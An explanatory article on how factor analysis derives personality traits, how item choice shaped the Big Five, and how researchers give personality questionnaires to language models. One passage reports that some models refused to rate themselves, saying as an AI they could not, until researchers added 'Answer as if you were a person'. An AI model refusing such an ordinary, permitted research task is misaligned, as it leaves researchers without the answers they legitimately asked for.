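# Personality factors, the choice of test items, and personality tests of language models

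## How factor analysis turns answers into personality traits

Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods that describe the correlations among many observed variables using a few unobserved ones, called factors. Psychologists have used it to study personality for most of a century. They ask many people to rate how well many short descriptions fit them, look at which descriptions tend to go together, and treat each cluster as a sign of an underlying trait. For example, people who call themselves talkative also tend to call themselves assertive and to say they are not reserved. Psychologists usually call whatever underlies this pattern extraversion.

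The best-known result of this work is the Big Five, five broad trait dimensions that most personality research now uses: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (or its opposite, emotional stability) and openness. In the past few years, researchers have given the same questionnaires to large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, and used the answers to produce profiles on the same five dimensions. One proposal is to use these profiles to distinguish a model's personas, which are the stable, recognisable sets of dispositions it can display.

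How much we can infer from these profiles depends partly on where the dimensions come from. Factor analysis summarises the correlations among the items a researcher chose to include, as answered by the respondents the researcher chose. Those answers are the only information about personality that the calculation uses, so it helps to work through a small table of them.

### From ratings to correlations

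Suppose six people rate how well four statements describe them, from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Psychologists call each statement an item. These four items come from a real questionnaire, but the answers are invented and tidier than real ones.

| Respondent | Is talkative | Is reserved | Does a thorough job | Can be somewhat careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 (3) | 3 | 4 (2) |
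| B | 1 | 5 (1) | 4 | 2 (4) |
| C | 3 | 2 (4) | 2 | 3 (3) |
| D | 5 | 1 (5) | 4 | 2 (4) |
| E | 2 | 3 (3) | 3 | 4 (2) |
| F | 3 | 4 (2) | 2 | 3 (3) |

Two of the items are reverse-keyed. Agreeing that one is reserved indicates low extraversion, and agreeing that one is careless indicates low conscientiousness. Before scoring, the researcher recodes these items by subtracting each rating from 6, which gives the numbers in brackets. A higher number then means more of the trait in every column.

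Next come the correlations. Every column here has a mean of 3. On "is talkative" the respondents' distances from that mean are +1, −2, 0, +2, −1 and 0, and on the recoded "is reserved" they are 0, −2, +1, +2, 0 and −1. Multiplying the two distances for each respondent and adding up the products gives 8. The squared distances add up to 10 in each column, so the correlation is 8/√(10 × 10) = 0.80. The same arithmetic gives 0.50 for thoroughness and recoded carelessness, and exactly 0 for each of the four pairs that mix the two topics. (This is the ordinary Pearson correlation, which treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. For ratings like these, a variant called the polychoric correlation often suits better.)

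*FactorFlow* (Tuazon, Olea and Juayong, 2026) points out that one can fit the factor model to a correlation matrix without the raw data, so the ratings themselves are no longer needed. If all six respondents had rated themselves one point higher on talkativeness, on a scale with room for it, the correlations would be the same, and so would the factors. Factor analysis describes only how respondents differ from each other, so it can't show what they have in common.

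### Choosing the number of factors

The researcher now has to decide how many factors to use, which the survey-methods paper *Risky Business* ranks as the most important decision in the procedure. The usual guides rely on eigenvalues, numbers computed from the correlation matrix that measure how much of the variation in the answers each successive dimension accounts for. The eigenvalues add up to the number of items. In the four-item example, they are 1.8, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.2.

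Under an old rule, the Kaiser criterion, researchers keep every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, on the grounds that a factor should account for more variance than a single item does. That gives two factors here. A scree plot shows the eigenvalues in descending order, and the researcher looks for the point where the line flattens out. In the example, the drop from 1.5 to 0.5 again suggests two factors. Critics find both methods too lenient, because chance alone pushes some eigenvalues above 1. Parallel analysis corrects for this. A computer generates many tables of random numbers, each the same size as the real table, and the researcher keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues are larger than those from the random tables.

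The toy table would fail that test. With only six rows, random answers to four items often produce a first eigenvalue of 1.8 or more. If six hundred people had answered in the same pattern, the eigenvalues from random answers would fall to just above 1, and both factors would pass.

The number of factors can be less clear in real data. *Translation, Content Validity, and Psychometric Evaluation of the Personality Inventory for DSM-5* compared a sample's answers to an Arabic version of a short inventory of problematic personality traits with 1,000 random datasets. The fifth eigenvalue was 1.09, which met the Kaiser criterion but fell below the 1.33 threshold from the random data, so parallel analysis supported four factors. The researchers extracted five anyway, because the theory behind the inventory specified five and a five-factor model had fitted the data acceptably on at least one measure.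 That choice is defensible, but it means the number five came partly from the theory.

### The factor model

The model itself is one line:

$$x = \Lambda f + e$$

Here $x$ is the list of one respondent's answers, after the researcher has rescaled every item to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The list $f$ is the respondent's unobserved standing on each factor. $\Lambda$ (capital lambda) is a table of loadings with one row per item and one column per factor. Each loading is the weight a factor has in the answer to an item. The last term, $e$, is the part of each answer that the factors don't explain, which comes from influences specific to that item and from noise. The model assumes that these leftover parts are unrelated to the factors and to each other.

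That assumption does most of the work. If the leftovers are unrelated, two items can correlate only because they share a factor, and when the factors are themselves uncorrelated, the correlation between two items equals the product of their loadings, summed over the factors. Extraction, the next step, means finding loadings whose products come as close as possible to the correlations in the data. For the toy table they are:

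| Item | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is talkative | 0.89 | 0 | 80% |
| Is reserved (recoded) | 0.89 | 0 | 80% |
| Does a thorough job | 0 | 0.71 | 50% |
| Can be somewhat careless (recoded) | 0 | 0.71 | 50% |

Multiplying 0.89 by 0.89 gives back the correlation of 0.80, and multiplying 0.71 by 0.71 gives back the 0.50. The table assumes that the two loadings in each pair are equal, but a single correlation fixes only their product, so 0.80 and 1.00 would fit as well as 0.89 and 0.89. With a third item for the same factor, there are three correlations to determine three loadings. This is one reason Fischer and Karl (2019), in *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R*, recommend at least three items per factor.

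After extracting the factors, the researcher usually rotates them, turning their axes to make the loadings easier to read. Rotation doesn't change the correlations that the model explains. The aim is normally a pattern psychologists call simple structure, like the one in the table, where each item loads strongly on one factor and weakly on the others.

The last step is to name each factor, which the researcher does by reading the items with high loadings on it and choosing a word for what they share. Fischer and Karl offer a crude rule of thumb for which items to count. An item should load above 0.5 on the main factor and at least 0.2 lower on any other. In the example, "extraversion" and "conscientiousness" are obvious names only to someone who already knows the literature, since "sociability" and "care" would fit the same numbers. With fifty items and seven factors, the researcher has 350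 loadings to look at, and Tuazon and colleagues describe interpreting a factor solution as both subjective and the most important part of the work.

Most users of an existing test score each trait by averaging a respondent's recoded answers to that trait's items, without running a factor analysis. Respondent D gets 5 for extraversion and B gets 1, while both get 4 for conscientiousness.

### Factors and principal components

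Many studies use principal component analysis instead of factor analysis, and often call it factor analysis. A principal component is a weighted sum of the answers, chosen to preserve as much of their variation as possible, and has no error term. A factor is a supposed cause of the answers, and each answer also has a part that the factor does not explain. Haggerty, Minotti and Bouharaoui (2023), in *Development of an individual index of social vulnerability*, describe the difference by the direction of arrows in a diagram, which run from the items to the component but from the factor to the items.

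In the toy table, the two extraversion items have loadings of 0.95 on the first component and 0.89 on the factor. The two conscientiousness items have component loadings of 0.87 and factor loadings of 0.71. Component loadings are higher because a component also includes the part of each answer that is specific to that item. The gap is widest where the items have least in common.

How much this matters in practice is a judgement call. Fischer and Karl observe that the two methods often produce similar results. Schreiber, in *Issues and recommendations for exploratory factor analysis and principal component analysis*, recommends the factor model to anyone who wants to identify unobserved traits. The choice matters most for what a researcher may claim afterwards. A component compresses a table of answers, and a researcher needs a further argument to call it a trait that produces those answers.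 Fitting a factor model doesn't provide that argument either, because the model assumes a common cause from the start.

### Testing a structure and comparing groups

The method described so far is exploratory factor analysis, which lets any item load on any factor and estimates the loadings from the data. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher first specifies which items load on which factors. For example, the first two items might load only on factor 1 and the other two only on factor 2. The researcher then checks how well a model with those restrictions reproduces the correlations.

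Two numbers usually summarise how well the model fits. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the proposed model fits than a baseline model in which no items correlate; values above 0.95 conventionally count as good. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the remaining misfit, adjusted for the model's complexity, and should be below about 0.06, though older practice accepted 0.08. Fischer and Karl warn against applying these cut-offs mechanically. Oddly, models with higher loadings, which means more reliable items, can appear to fit worse.

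Other tools compare the factors of two groups. Tucker's congruence coefficient is the cosine similarity of two factors' loadings on the same items:

$$\phi = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2 \; \sum_i b_i^2}}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the loadings of item $i$ in the two groups. By convention, values from 0.85 to 0.94 indicate fair similarity, and values of 0.95 or more indicate that the factors are practically the same. The coefficient looks only at the shape of the pattern, so a factor whose loadings are all half as large in the second group still scores a perfect 1.

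Measurement invariance is a stricter requirement than this. It requires the test to relate to the trait in the same way in both groups. Configural invariance means that the same items belong to the same factors, and metric invariance means that their loadings are also equal. Scalar invariance also requires that two respondents with the same level of the trait give the same answer on average, whichever group they belong to. A difference between the groups' average scores can be read as a difference in the trait only if scalar invariance holds. If one group uses the word "talkative" more generously, its members will look more extraverted than they are. Fischer and Karl complain that researchers too often find that invariance fails and then compare the averages anyway.

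### Why a high alpha is not enough

The statistic that papers report most often about a test is Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently respondents answer the items of one scale. In its standardised form it depends on only two things, the number of items $k$ and their average correlation $\bar r$:

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}$$

For the two extraversion items in the toy table alpha is 0.89. Researchers commonly treat 0.70 as acceptable and 0.90 as excellent.

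A high alpha doesn't show that the items measure one thing, or that they measure the trait in the test's title. A single scale made of all four toy items mixes two unrelated traits, and its alpha is a poor 0.53. With ten items of each kind and the same correlations as before, alpha rises to about 0.90, though the scale still mixes the same two traits. The correlations in this example are unusually high, but alpha also rises with length when they are lower. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia* cites a calculation by the psychologist Jose Cortina for a scale with three independent dimensions and correlations of 0.30 within each dimension. Alpha is 0.28 with six items and 0.64 with eighteen.

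A test author can also raise alpha by choosing items that are nearly the same. Ten rewordings of "I am talkative" would give a high alpha but measure only talkativeness, which is one part of extraversion. *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions* (Steger, Jankowsky and colleagues, 2022) describes how selecting items for consistency narrows a test in this way until it no longer covers the trait its author set out to measure.

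Respondents can be consistent for the wrong reason. If everyone answered according to how good they wanted to look, the answers would still agree with each other. Showing that a test measures the intended trait therefore requires evidence from outside the scale. The scores should correlate strongly with another test of the same trait, more weakly with tests of other traits, and in the expected direction with outcomes the trait should predict.

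### The Big Five and their questionnaires

The items below illustrate the five dimensions. Most come from the Big Five Inventory (BFI), as reproduced in *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), a paper on psychometric tests of language models. The reverse-keyed openness item comes from the BFI's successor, which UC San Diego lists online.

| Dimension | Agreement raises the score | Agreement lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
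| Extraversion | is talkative | is reserved |
| Agreeableness | is helpful and unselfish with others | tends to find fault with others |
| Conscientiousness | does a thorough job | can be somewhat careless |
| Neuroticism | is depressed, blue | is relaxed, handles stress well |
| Openness | is original, comes up with new ideas | has little interest in abstract ideas |

The BFI has 44 items, all short phrases of this kind. In *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, Soto and John revised it into a 60-item version that divides each dimension into three narrower traits, called facets. The IPIP-NEO has 300 statements, 60 for each dimension, and is a free counterpart to a commercial test, the Revised NEO Personality Inventory. A 120-item version is also widely used.

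The HEXACO-60 uses a different model with six dimensions. In *The HEXACO–60*, Ashton and Lee (2009) chose ten items for each dimension from a longer inventory. The added dimension is honesty-humility. People who score high on it avoid manipulating others for personal gain and feel little temptation to break rules. The other five have names similar to the Big Five, except that "emotionality" replaces neuroticism, but their content does not match exactly.

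### Putting a questionnaire to a language model

A language model receives a questionnaire as text. For *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues put each item in its own prompt, with an instruction before it and the answer scale after it, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. Where they had access to the probabilities that the model assigned to possible continuations, they took the most probable of the options "1" to "5" as the answer. Elsewhere they used software that restricts the model to those options. Other researchers let the model write freely and look for a number in the reply. The answer can then depend on a setting called temperature. At zero the model gives its most probable answer, and at higher values it picks less probable ones more often. In the study for *LLMs Simulate Big Five Personality Traits* (2024),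 some models refused, replying that as an AI they could not assess themselves, so the researchers added the line "Answer as if you were a person" to one version of their prompt.

A further difficulty with language models is that a model given one fixed prompt at temperature zero fills in only one row of the table, and correlations can't be calculated from a single row. Researchers therefore have to create differences between rows. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) tested each of 12 models with three system prompts (standing instructions that precede the conversation), three temperatures and three repetitions, which gave 27 answers per item for each model. Serapio-García and colleagues combined 50 short self-descriptions, such as that of someone who works in an animal shelter and likes mushroom ravioli, with five wordings of the instruction and five of the answer scale, which gave 1,250 rows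 for each model. Most of the variation between rows comes from text that the researchers put into the prompt, rather than from existing differences between people, as in a human study.

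## From dictionary words to the Big Five

Researchers choose the columns of the table, the items, as well as its rows. Most Big Five items descend from lists of English words that psychologists took from a dictionary. They started there because of the lexical hypothesis, the idea that the personality differences a community cares about end up in its language, and that the more a difference matters, the more likely the language is to have a single word for it.

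A factor analysis of words can reveal personality only if both parts of this hypothesis about vocabulary hold in a fairly strong form. A trait with no words has no column in the table and can't appear as a factor, so the dictionary has to cover every broad disposition worth measuring. Saucier and Srivastava (2012) caution in *What Makes a Good Structural Model of Personality?* that it may not. People describe each other for practical reasons, such as deciding whom to hire or marry, and the vocabulary they develop for that purpose may lack something a scientist needs.

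Researchers use the part about single words to justify analysing adjectives instead of longer descriptions, but it also has to justify letting the number of words for a trait determine the size of a factor. The largest eigenvalue is 1.8 for two items that correlate at 0.80, as in the toy table, and 8.2 for ten items that all correlate at 0.80. A trait with only one word can't form a factor, because a factor needs at least two items that correlate. So the analyst has to assume that traits have many near-synonyms because they are important, and not for some other reason, such as people's enjoyment of inventing insults.

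Neither part explains why people's ratings of the words correlate. Someone who claims to be talkative will usually deny being silent, and part of the reason is simply that they know what the words mean. (Some researchers have since tried to compute personality factors from text alone, with no respondents.)

### How 18,000 words became 35 variables

In 1884, the scientist Francis Galton sampled pages from the index of Roget's Thesaurus and estimated that it contained at least a thousand words for character, each with its own shade of meaning but also overlapping with others. Later psychologists listed such words from whole dictionaries, then shortened their lists.

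| Researcher | Terms or variables | Rule for keeping them |
|---|---|---|
| Galton, 1884 | about 1,000 (estimate) | Words for character in a thesaurus |
| Allport and Odbert, 1936 | 17,953 | Dictionary words that can distinguish one person's behaviour from another's |
| | 4,504 | Stable traits only |
| Cattell, 1940s | 160 clusters | Trait words grouped by similar meaning |
| | 67 clusters | Reduced using the ratings that 100 people gave each other |
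| | 35 variables | Clusters that other published rating studies confirmed |
| Fiske, 1949 | 22 variables | Simplified versions of Cattell's |
| Norman, 1963 | 20 scales | The four that he thought best represented each of five factors |
| Norman, 1967 | 18,125 | Allport and Odbert's list, updated from a newer dictionary |
| | about 2,800 | Stable traits, without obscure, purely evaluative or purely physical terms |
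| | 1,431 | Terms in his final classification of traits |
| Goldberg, 1990 | 1,710 adjectives | Trait adjectives, starting from Norman's list |
| | 475 adjectives | Very common trait adjectives |
| Goldberg, 1992 | 100 adjectives | Adjectives that marked one factor and no other |

The cut from 17,953 terms to 4,504 was a matter of judgement. Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert sorted their words into four columns. The first held traits, such as "sociable" and "aggressive". The others held 4,541 words for passing states ("frantic"), 5,226 evaluations ("worthy") and 3,682 other words, including physical descriptions ("lean") and talents ("gifted"). When they asked three other people to do the sorting, average agreement was only about 47%. They published Odbert's sorting, and most later research began with his column of traits. Leaving out the evaluations also followed from Allport's view, as Saucier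 and Srivastava explain, that the more a word evaluates someone, the less it has to do with personality.

Raymond Cattell took up the list in the 1940s, before electronic computers were available for factor analysis. Analyzing all 4,504 terms would have required about ten million correlations. He reduced the list to 35 variables, which required 595. John, Naumann and Soto (2008), in *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy*, attribute this reduction, which removed more than 99% of the terms, mainly to the limits on calculation.

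Computing limits forced Cattell to keep his list short, but they don't explain which variables were on it. According to Johnson (2023), in *Five Strong and Recurrent Personality Factors*, Cattell made the last cut by comparing his 67 clusters with those in a dozen published studies and keeping the ones that other investigators had confirmed. This was a reasonable guard against flukes, but it excluded any trait that nobody had studied. The surviving variables were also rather complicated. One ran from "sophisticated, intelligent, assertive" to "simple, stupid, submissive", so a rater had to give a single score to someone who was intelligent but submissive.

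Goldberg writes in *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits* that intelligence dropped out of Cattell's list of variables by accident. Cattell had written variables for intellect but replaced them with an intelligence test in his 1947 study, and then left the test out of later studies. Researchers who reused his list therefore had almost no direct measures of intellect. They found a fifth factor, but it was based on items such as "polished" and "cultured", and they called it Culture. When Goldberg and others put words for intellect back in, the factor looked more like intellect or imagination.

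### Five factors, first from one list and then from others

Cattell's analyses of the 35 variables gave 11 factors in one study and 12 in another. In 1949, Donald Fiske used simplified versions of 22 of these variables and found five factors, with similar results for self-ratings, peer ratings and ratings by trained staff. Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal, two US Air Force psychologists, suspected that the numbers differed because Cattell and Fiske had rotated their factors differently. Cattell had used an oblique rotation, which allows factors to correlate, while Fiske had used an orthogonal one, which keeps them uncorrelated.

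In their 1961 report, Tupes and Christal reanalysed eight existing samples with the same orthogonal method. Two samples came from Fiske, two from Cattell and four from their own earlier work. The subjects ranged from airmen with a high-school education to graduate students. Some raters had known the person for three days and others for more than a year. Computer time was so expensive that Tupes and Christal did most of the calculations on a desk calculator and used an IBM 650 for the rotation in only one sample. In seven samples they found five strong factors "and nothing more of any consequence", which they named surgency (now called extraversion), agreeableness, dependability, emotional stability and culture. In the eighth, the only sample of women, the culture factor split in two.

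This is good evidence that the five factors do not depend on who rates whom. It is weaker evidence about personality in general, because every sample used at least 22 of Cattell's 35 variables, and changing the raters does not restore the words he dropped.

Warren Norman's 1963 study, which made the five factors widely known, had an even narrower design. Norman took four rating scales for each of Tupes and Christal's factors and recovered the same five. He might not have recovered them if, for example, ratings on the four conscientiousness scales had not correlated with each other. But he was very unlikely to find a sixth factor, because he had chosen all twenty scales to represent those five.

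John Digman also arrived at five factors, although he had favoured about ten until 1978, when he was preparing old correlation matrices for a class. According to Goldberg, Digman first found clerical errors in two of Cattell's matrices. He then saw that solutions with six or more factors did not match from one study to the next, while solutions with five matched closely. Digman had hoped to confirm his ten factors, so wishful thinking is a less likely explanation for this result. However, the data came largely from Cattell's variables.

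Norman thought Cattell's list was a product of the technical limits of its time and that a fuller sample of English would turn up more dimensions, so he went back to the dictionary and compiled the 1967 list in the table. He never tested this prediction, but Goldberg did, by having people rate themselves on 1,710 adjectives. Goldberg combined the answers into 75 scores, one for each category of meaning into which Norman had sorted his terms. A factor analysis of these scores gave the expected five factors, which barely changed when he rotated more than five.

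Norman's categories could have shaped that result, since Goldberg analysed category scores rather than single words. To rule this out, he ran two more studies with shorter lists of common words. For one he grouped 475 common adjectives into 131 sets of close synonyms, and both self-ratings and peer ratings again gave the five factors. Gerard Saucier and Goldberg later got nearly the same result from 435 familiar adjectives without grouping them first. Saucier and Srivastava say that English studies of this kind identified the Big Five decisively, and the studies do resolve Norman's worry about Cattell's 35 variables. Some earlier choices remain, though, because the pools still consisted mainly of words that someone had classified as traits.

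Goldberg then produced the short adjective lists that many researchers went on to use, deliberately choosing words that fit the factors. His 1992 list of 100 adjectives includes only those that clearly mark one factor. This makes the list an efficient measure of the Big Five, but finding five factors with it is weak evidence that the wider vocabulary has five.

### From adjectives to sentences

In *The lexical approach to personality* (1988), John, Angleitner and Ostendorf called the five factors a useful but not final framework, because psychologists were still debating their number and meaning. Over the next few years, questionnaire developers began to keep or drop items according to how well they fitted these five factors.

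Paul Costa and Robert McCrae's NEO inventory began with three dimensions, neuroticism, extraversion and openness, whose initials gave it its name. Costa and McCrae had found these dimensions in the 1970s by looking for clusters in the scales of Cattell's questionnaire, the 16PF. The 16PF had grown out of the same list of 35 variables, so the NEO was not a wholly independent discovery. In 1983 Costa and McCrae invited Goldberg to Baltimore, where he argued that they needed five dimensions. They had already given 40 of his adjective scales to their own sample, and they soon added agreeableness and conscientiousness. Goldberg describes the two new scales as "grafted onto" the original three.

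Costa and McCrae divided extraversion into six facets, one of them warmth, before they had a scale for agreeableness. They kept warmth under extraversion when they added that scale, although in several adjective studies it belongs more with agreeableness. Openness in the NEO is also broader than the fifth factor in the adjective studies, and includes a willingness to reconsider one's values and to try unfamiliar things.

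Selecting items for high loadings can leave a scale's coverage uneven, as it did in Costa and McCrae's 60-item short form, the NEO-FFI. Of its twelve agreeableness items, five concern altruism and three concern compliance, but none concerns modesty, one of the six facets of agreeableness in the full test. The scale was this uneven even after Costa and McCrae had adjusted the selection to improve its coverage.

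The BFI has a different history. Oliver John asked ten judges to read the main Big Five studies published by 1988, then sort the 300 words of an existing adjective checklist into the five dimensions or a sixth category, "other". For 112 of the words, at least 90% of the judges agreed on one of the five dimensions, and these words became the core definition. John tested them on 280 people whom psychologists had observed over a weekend, and all but one loaded on the expected factor. This result supports the judges' reading of the literature, but it can't show whether the other 188 adjectives contained a further dimension, because the analysis didn't include them.

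John and two colleagues then turned core adjectives into short phrases, because people answer single adjectives less consistently than adjectives with some explanation. "Original" became "Is original, comes up with new ideas", and "persevering" became "Perseveres until the task is finished". They chose the final items using factor analyses of student samples. They had also written openness items about conventionality and flexible behaviour, but dropped them because they did not correlate well enough with the rest of the scale. This was sensible because it made the scale more consistent, but it means researchers can't use the BFI to find out whether unconventional people are also imaginative.

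Goldberg later set up the International Personality Item Pool, a free collection of short statements, such as "I worry about things", from which anyone can assemble a scale. The pool is much larger and more varied than any one Big Five test. For the IPIP-NEO, however, researchers picked statements from the pool to match the scales of the NEO, so it has the NEO's five dimensions and the six facets of each.

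The different routes led to similar tests. John and colleagues gave 829 Berkeley students the BFI, the NEO-FFI and a 40-adjective version of Goldberg's list. Scores for the same dimension on two tests correlated at 0.75 on average, or 0.93 when corrected for measurement error, while correlations between different dimensions averaged 0.19. Agreement was lowest between the adjective list and the NEO-FFI, where the corrected correlations for neuroticism and openness fell below 0.80. Someone who scores high on openness on one of these two tests may therefore score noticeably lower on the other.

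### Block's objection

In 1995, the psychologist Jack Block, who had long defended a two-dimensional model of ego-control and ego-resiliency, published the best-known attack on the five-factor approach. He mainly argued that researchers had built the five factors into their variables before the analysis began. Many studies used Cattell's variables or markers chosen to represent the five, so repeatedly finding the same factors was weaker evidence than it seemed. He also objected to taking scientific concepts from laypeople's vocabulary, and complained that no theory explained why there should be these five factors.

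The history above supports much of the first charge. The charge applies to Tupes and Christal, even more strongly to Norman's 1963 study, and to any test whose items were selected by their loadings on the five factors. Goldberg's best reply is his work with the 1,710 adjectives and the shorter lists of common words, where Cattell's selection no longer determined the results. He can also cite the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who reported in 1934, before Cattell's work, that five factors were enough to account for 1,300 people's descriptions of someone they knew, made using 60 common adjectives. But Goldberg himself says Thurstone's adjectives were too haphazard a collection to have produced today's five factors, so the two results match mostly in the number of factors.

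The rest of Block's charge concerns the rules for choosing which words to include. Goldberg does not deny that these rules matter, and before Block's article appeared, Peabody and Goldberg had already called the selection of variables "by far the most important influence" on any factor structure. Saucier and Srivastava go further and conclude that the Big Five appear as the first five factors only under certain selection rules, which usually exclude strongly evaluative words and words for moods. Block was probably wrong to suspect that the five factors were an accident of Cattell's list, but he was right that they depend on earlier choices about what to include, and some of those choices go back to Allport and Odbert.

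The complaint about lay vocabulary is harder to settle, because the two sides partly disagree about what personality psychology is for. Johnson presents the critics' case with examples from other sciences, such as biology, which had to abandon the everyday classification of whales as fish to make progress. In their 1995 reply to Block, Goldberg and Saucier argued that everyday concepts are necessary but not sufficient for a science of personality. On this view, psychologists can use the dictionary to find traits they must not ignore, and they can add others.

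Experts' own interests also influence which traits they choose. Saucier and Srivastava observe that clinical tests focus heavily on neuroticism, although it accounts for the second-smallest share of the Big Five variation in studies of ordinary vocabulary. This is probably because clinicians see many anxious and unhappy people. Another response is to claim less for the five factors. In *The Five-Factor Model Describes the Structure of Social Perceptions*, a commentary on a later article by Block, Srivastava treats them as a description of how people perceive one another. Ordinary words are clearly the right material for that, but a dimension of perception need not correspond to any single mechanism inside the person.

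Costa and McCrae (1995), in *Solid ground in the wetlands of personality*, replied that Block had missed the usefulness of a common classification of traits and had overlooked evidence that answered his concerns. They argued that support for the five factors extended well beyond the word lists and questionnaires he had reviewed, though they found many of his suggestions for better research valuable.

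Later findings partly support their case. Johnson cites research in which genetic differences account for about half of the variation in each Big Five trait, and a review in which personality predicted mortality, divorce and occupational success about as well as cognitive ability did. These results would be hard to explain if the scores reflected only shared habits of speech. They give less support to the choice of five traits or to where the boundaries between them are drawn. Goldberg's reply to another rival, Hans Eysenck, shows why. Eysenck combined low agreeableness and low conscientiousness into one trait, psychoticism, and defended it by listing what it correlated with. Goldberg answered that any blend of two traits will correlate with whatever either of them correlates with.

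## How the choice of items changes the factors

Block and Goldberg both accepted that a factor analysis depends on the items in it. A simple case shows how strong the dependence is. Suppose a pool has $k$ items about one trait, every pair of them correlates at $r$, and none of them correlates with any other item in the pool. The largest eigenvalue of that group is

$$\lambda = 1 + (k-1)\,r$$

If $k$ items all correlate with each other at a positive $r$, the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix is $1 + (k-1)r$. This is the sum of one row of the matrix, where each item correlates at 1 with itself and at $r$ with the $k-1$ others. With correlations of 0.5, three honesty items produce an eigenvalue of 2.0 and ten produce 5.5. A single honesty item can't form a common factor, because its eigenvalue of 1 is only its own variance, which the factor model assigns to the error term.

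Suppose a pool has ten items for each of the Big Five and three for honesty, all with these correlations. The first five eigenvalues are 5.5, the sixth is 2.0 and the rest are 0.5. The Kaiser criterion would keep six factors, but a researcher who expects five, or who notices the steep drop after the fifth, could easily keep only five. If the researcher replaces seven of the extraversion items with honesty items, extraversion becomes the small sixth factor, even though the people taking the test have the same personalities as before.

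Psychologists call a factor big when it accounts for a lot of the variance in a particular pool of items. A factor can be big because the trait affects much of what people do, because the language has many synonyms for the trait, or because a test author wrote many items about it. Psychologists can't tell from the eigenvalue which of these reasons applies.

Real items also correlate across traits, so a trait with few items often merges into a neighbouring factor. This happened to honesty in Peabody and Goldberg's *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors* (1989), which used 57 pairs of opposites, such as bold–timid, to represent the common trait adjectives of English. Three pairs concerned honesty, morality and fairness. When judges rated how similar the words were in meaning, these pairs formed a small factor of their own. When students rated themselves or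 people they knew, the factor disappeared, and the three pairs loaded on agreeableness and conscientiousness instead. One likely reason is that the students differed little in how honest they claimed to be. Their self-ratings on the three pairs averaged more than 7 out of 9 and varied less than their ratings on most other pairs.

The same paper offers rough evidence that a factor accounts for more of the variance when more items measure it. Only 4 of the 57 pairs concerned emotional stability, compared with 6 of Cattell's 35 variables. In ratings that covered both liked and disliked people, emotional stability accounted for 4% of the variance with the 57 pairs, but for an average of 12% in the eight samples that Tupes and Christal had analysed with Cattell's variables. Peabody and Goldberg had 12 pairs for conscientiousness and impulse control, to which Cattell had only two clear counterparts,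 and conscientiousness accounted for 14% of the variance with their pairs but 8% with Cattell's variables. The studies also differed in their raters and the people rated, so item selection may not explain the whole difference.

### The same people with different words

Saucier (1997), in *Effects of Variable Selection on the Factor Structure of Person Descriptors*, ran a better-controlled test by keeping the same people and changing only the words. He started with more than 3,000 adjectives of every kind, including words for moods, looks and reputation. Students and local residents rated how often people use each word to describe someone, and he kept the 500 most familiar, except for a few unsuitable ones such as "pregnant" and "bald".

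Fifteen graduate students then sorted the words into categories. A majority classed only 89 of the 500 as dispositions, the category closest to what Allport and Odbert meant by traits. A majority classed 183 as social evaluations, such as "admirable", 85 as temporary states and 38 as descriptions of appearance. The students reached no majority on the other 105. By this count, less than a fifth of the common words for describing people are clearly trait words.

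Seven hundred adults rated themselves on all 500 words, and 201 students rated an acquaintance. Saucier standardised each person's answers, a step called ipsatising, to remove differences in how people use the rating scale. He then extracted from two to ten factors from each of four selections of the words. To find out which solutions were stable, he compared the factors from self-ratings with those from acquaintance ratings, using Tucker's congruence coefficient. He also split each set of words into random halves and correlated the halves' factor scores. The table shows the average of the two measures.

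| Words included | Number of words | 3 factors | 5 factors | 6 factors | 7 factors | 8 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 500 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| All except physical terms | 455 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Dispositions, broadly defined | 252 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Dispositions and states | 239 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Saucier concluded that five factors suit a pool of dispositions and seven suit a wider pool. The results give this some support, since stability falls after seven factors in the two wide selections and after fewer in the narrow ones, but the differences are small. With the 252 broad dispositions, six factors were almost exactly as stable as five. The three-factor result is much better supported. The three factors resembled extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness, and corresponding factors from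 different selections correlated at 0.95 or higher.

The two additional factors in the wide pools were attractiveness, with words such as "beautiful" and "glamorous", and a factor of extremely negative words such as "evil", "corrupt" and "good-for-nothing". The second is an odd mixture that also includes "homeless" and "blind", but almost nobody applies any of these words to themselves. Saucier found that the words with the most lopsided distributions of answers all loaded on this factor, and that it vanished from the self-ratings when he didn't ipsatise them. The factor may therefore partly reflect how people use rating scales.

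Whether attractiveness belongs in a model of personality depends on how you define personality. Researchers have good reason to include it if they study how people see each other, and to leave it out if they study what people tend to do. They have to decide before they choose the words, so the analysis can't settle the question.

### Five factors in a questionnaire built for five

Even with a Big Five questionnaire, the number of factors can depend on the analyst's choices. *Principled failure to detect a five-factor structure in a canonical Big Five measure* used principal component analysis on the single items of the NEO-PI-R, Costa and McCrae's full-length test, and found no systematic tendency toward five factors unless someone imposed a selection from above.

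Most analyses of the NEO-PI-R start from its 30 facet scores. In *A Psychometric Replication Study of the NEO-PI-R Structure*, Schimmack (2019) fitted a Big Five model to these scores and found a pattern that broadly matched the theory, with exceptions such as the excitement-seeking facet.

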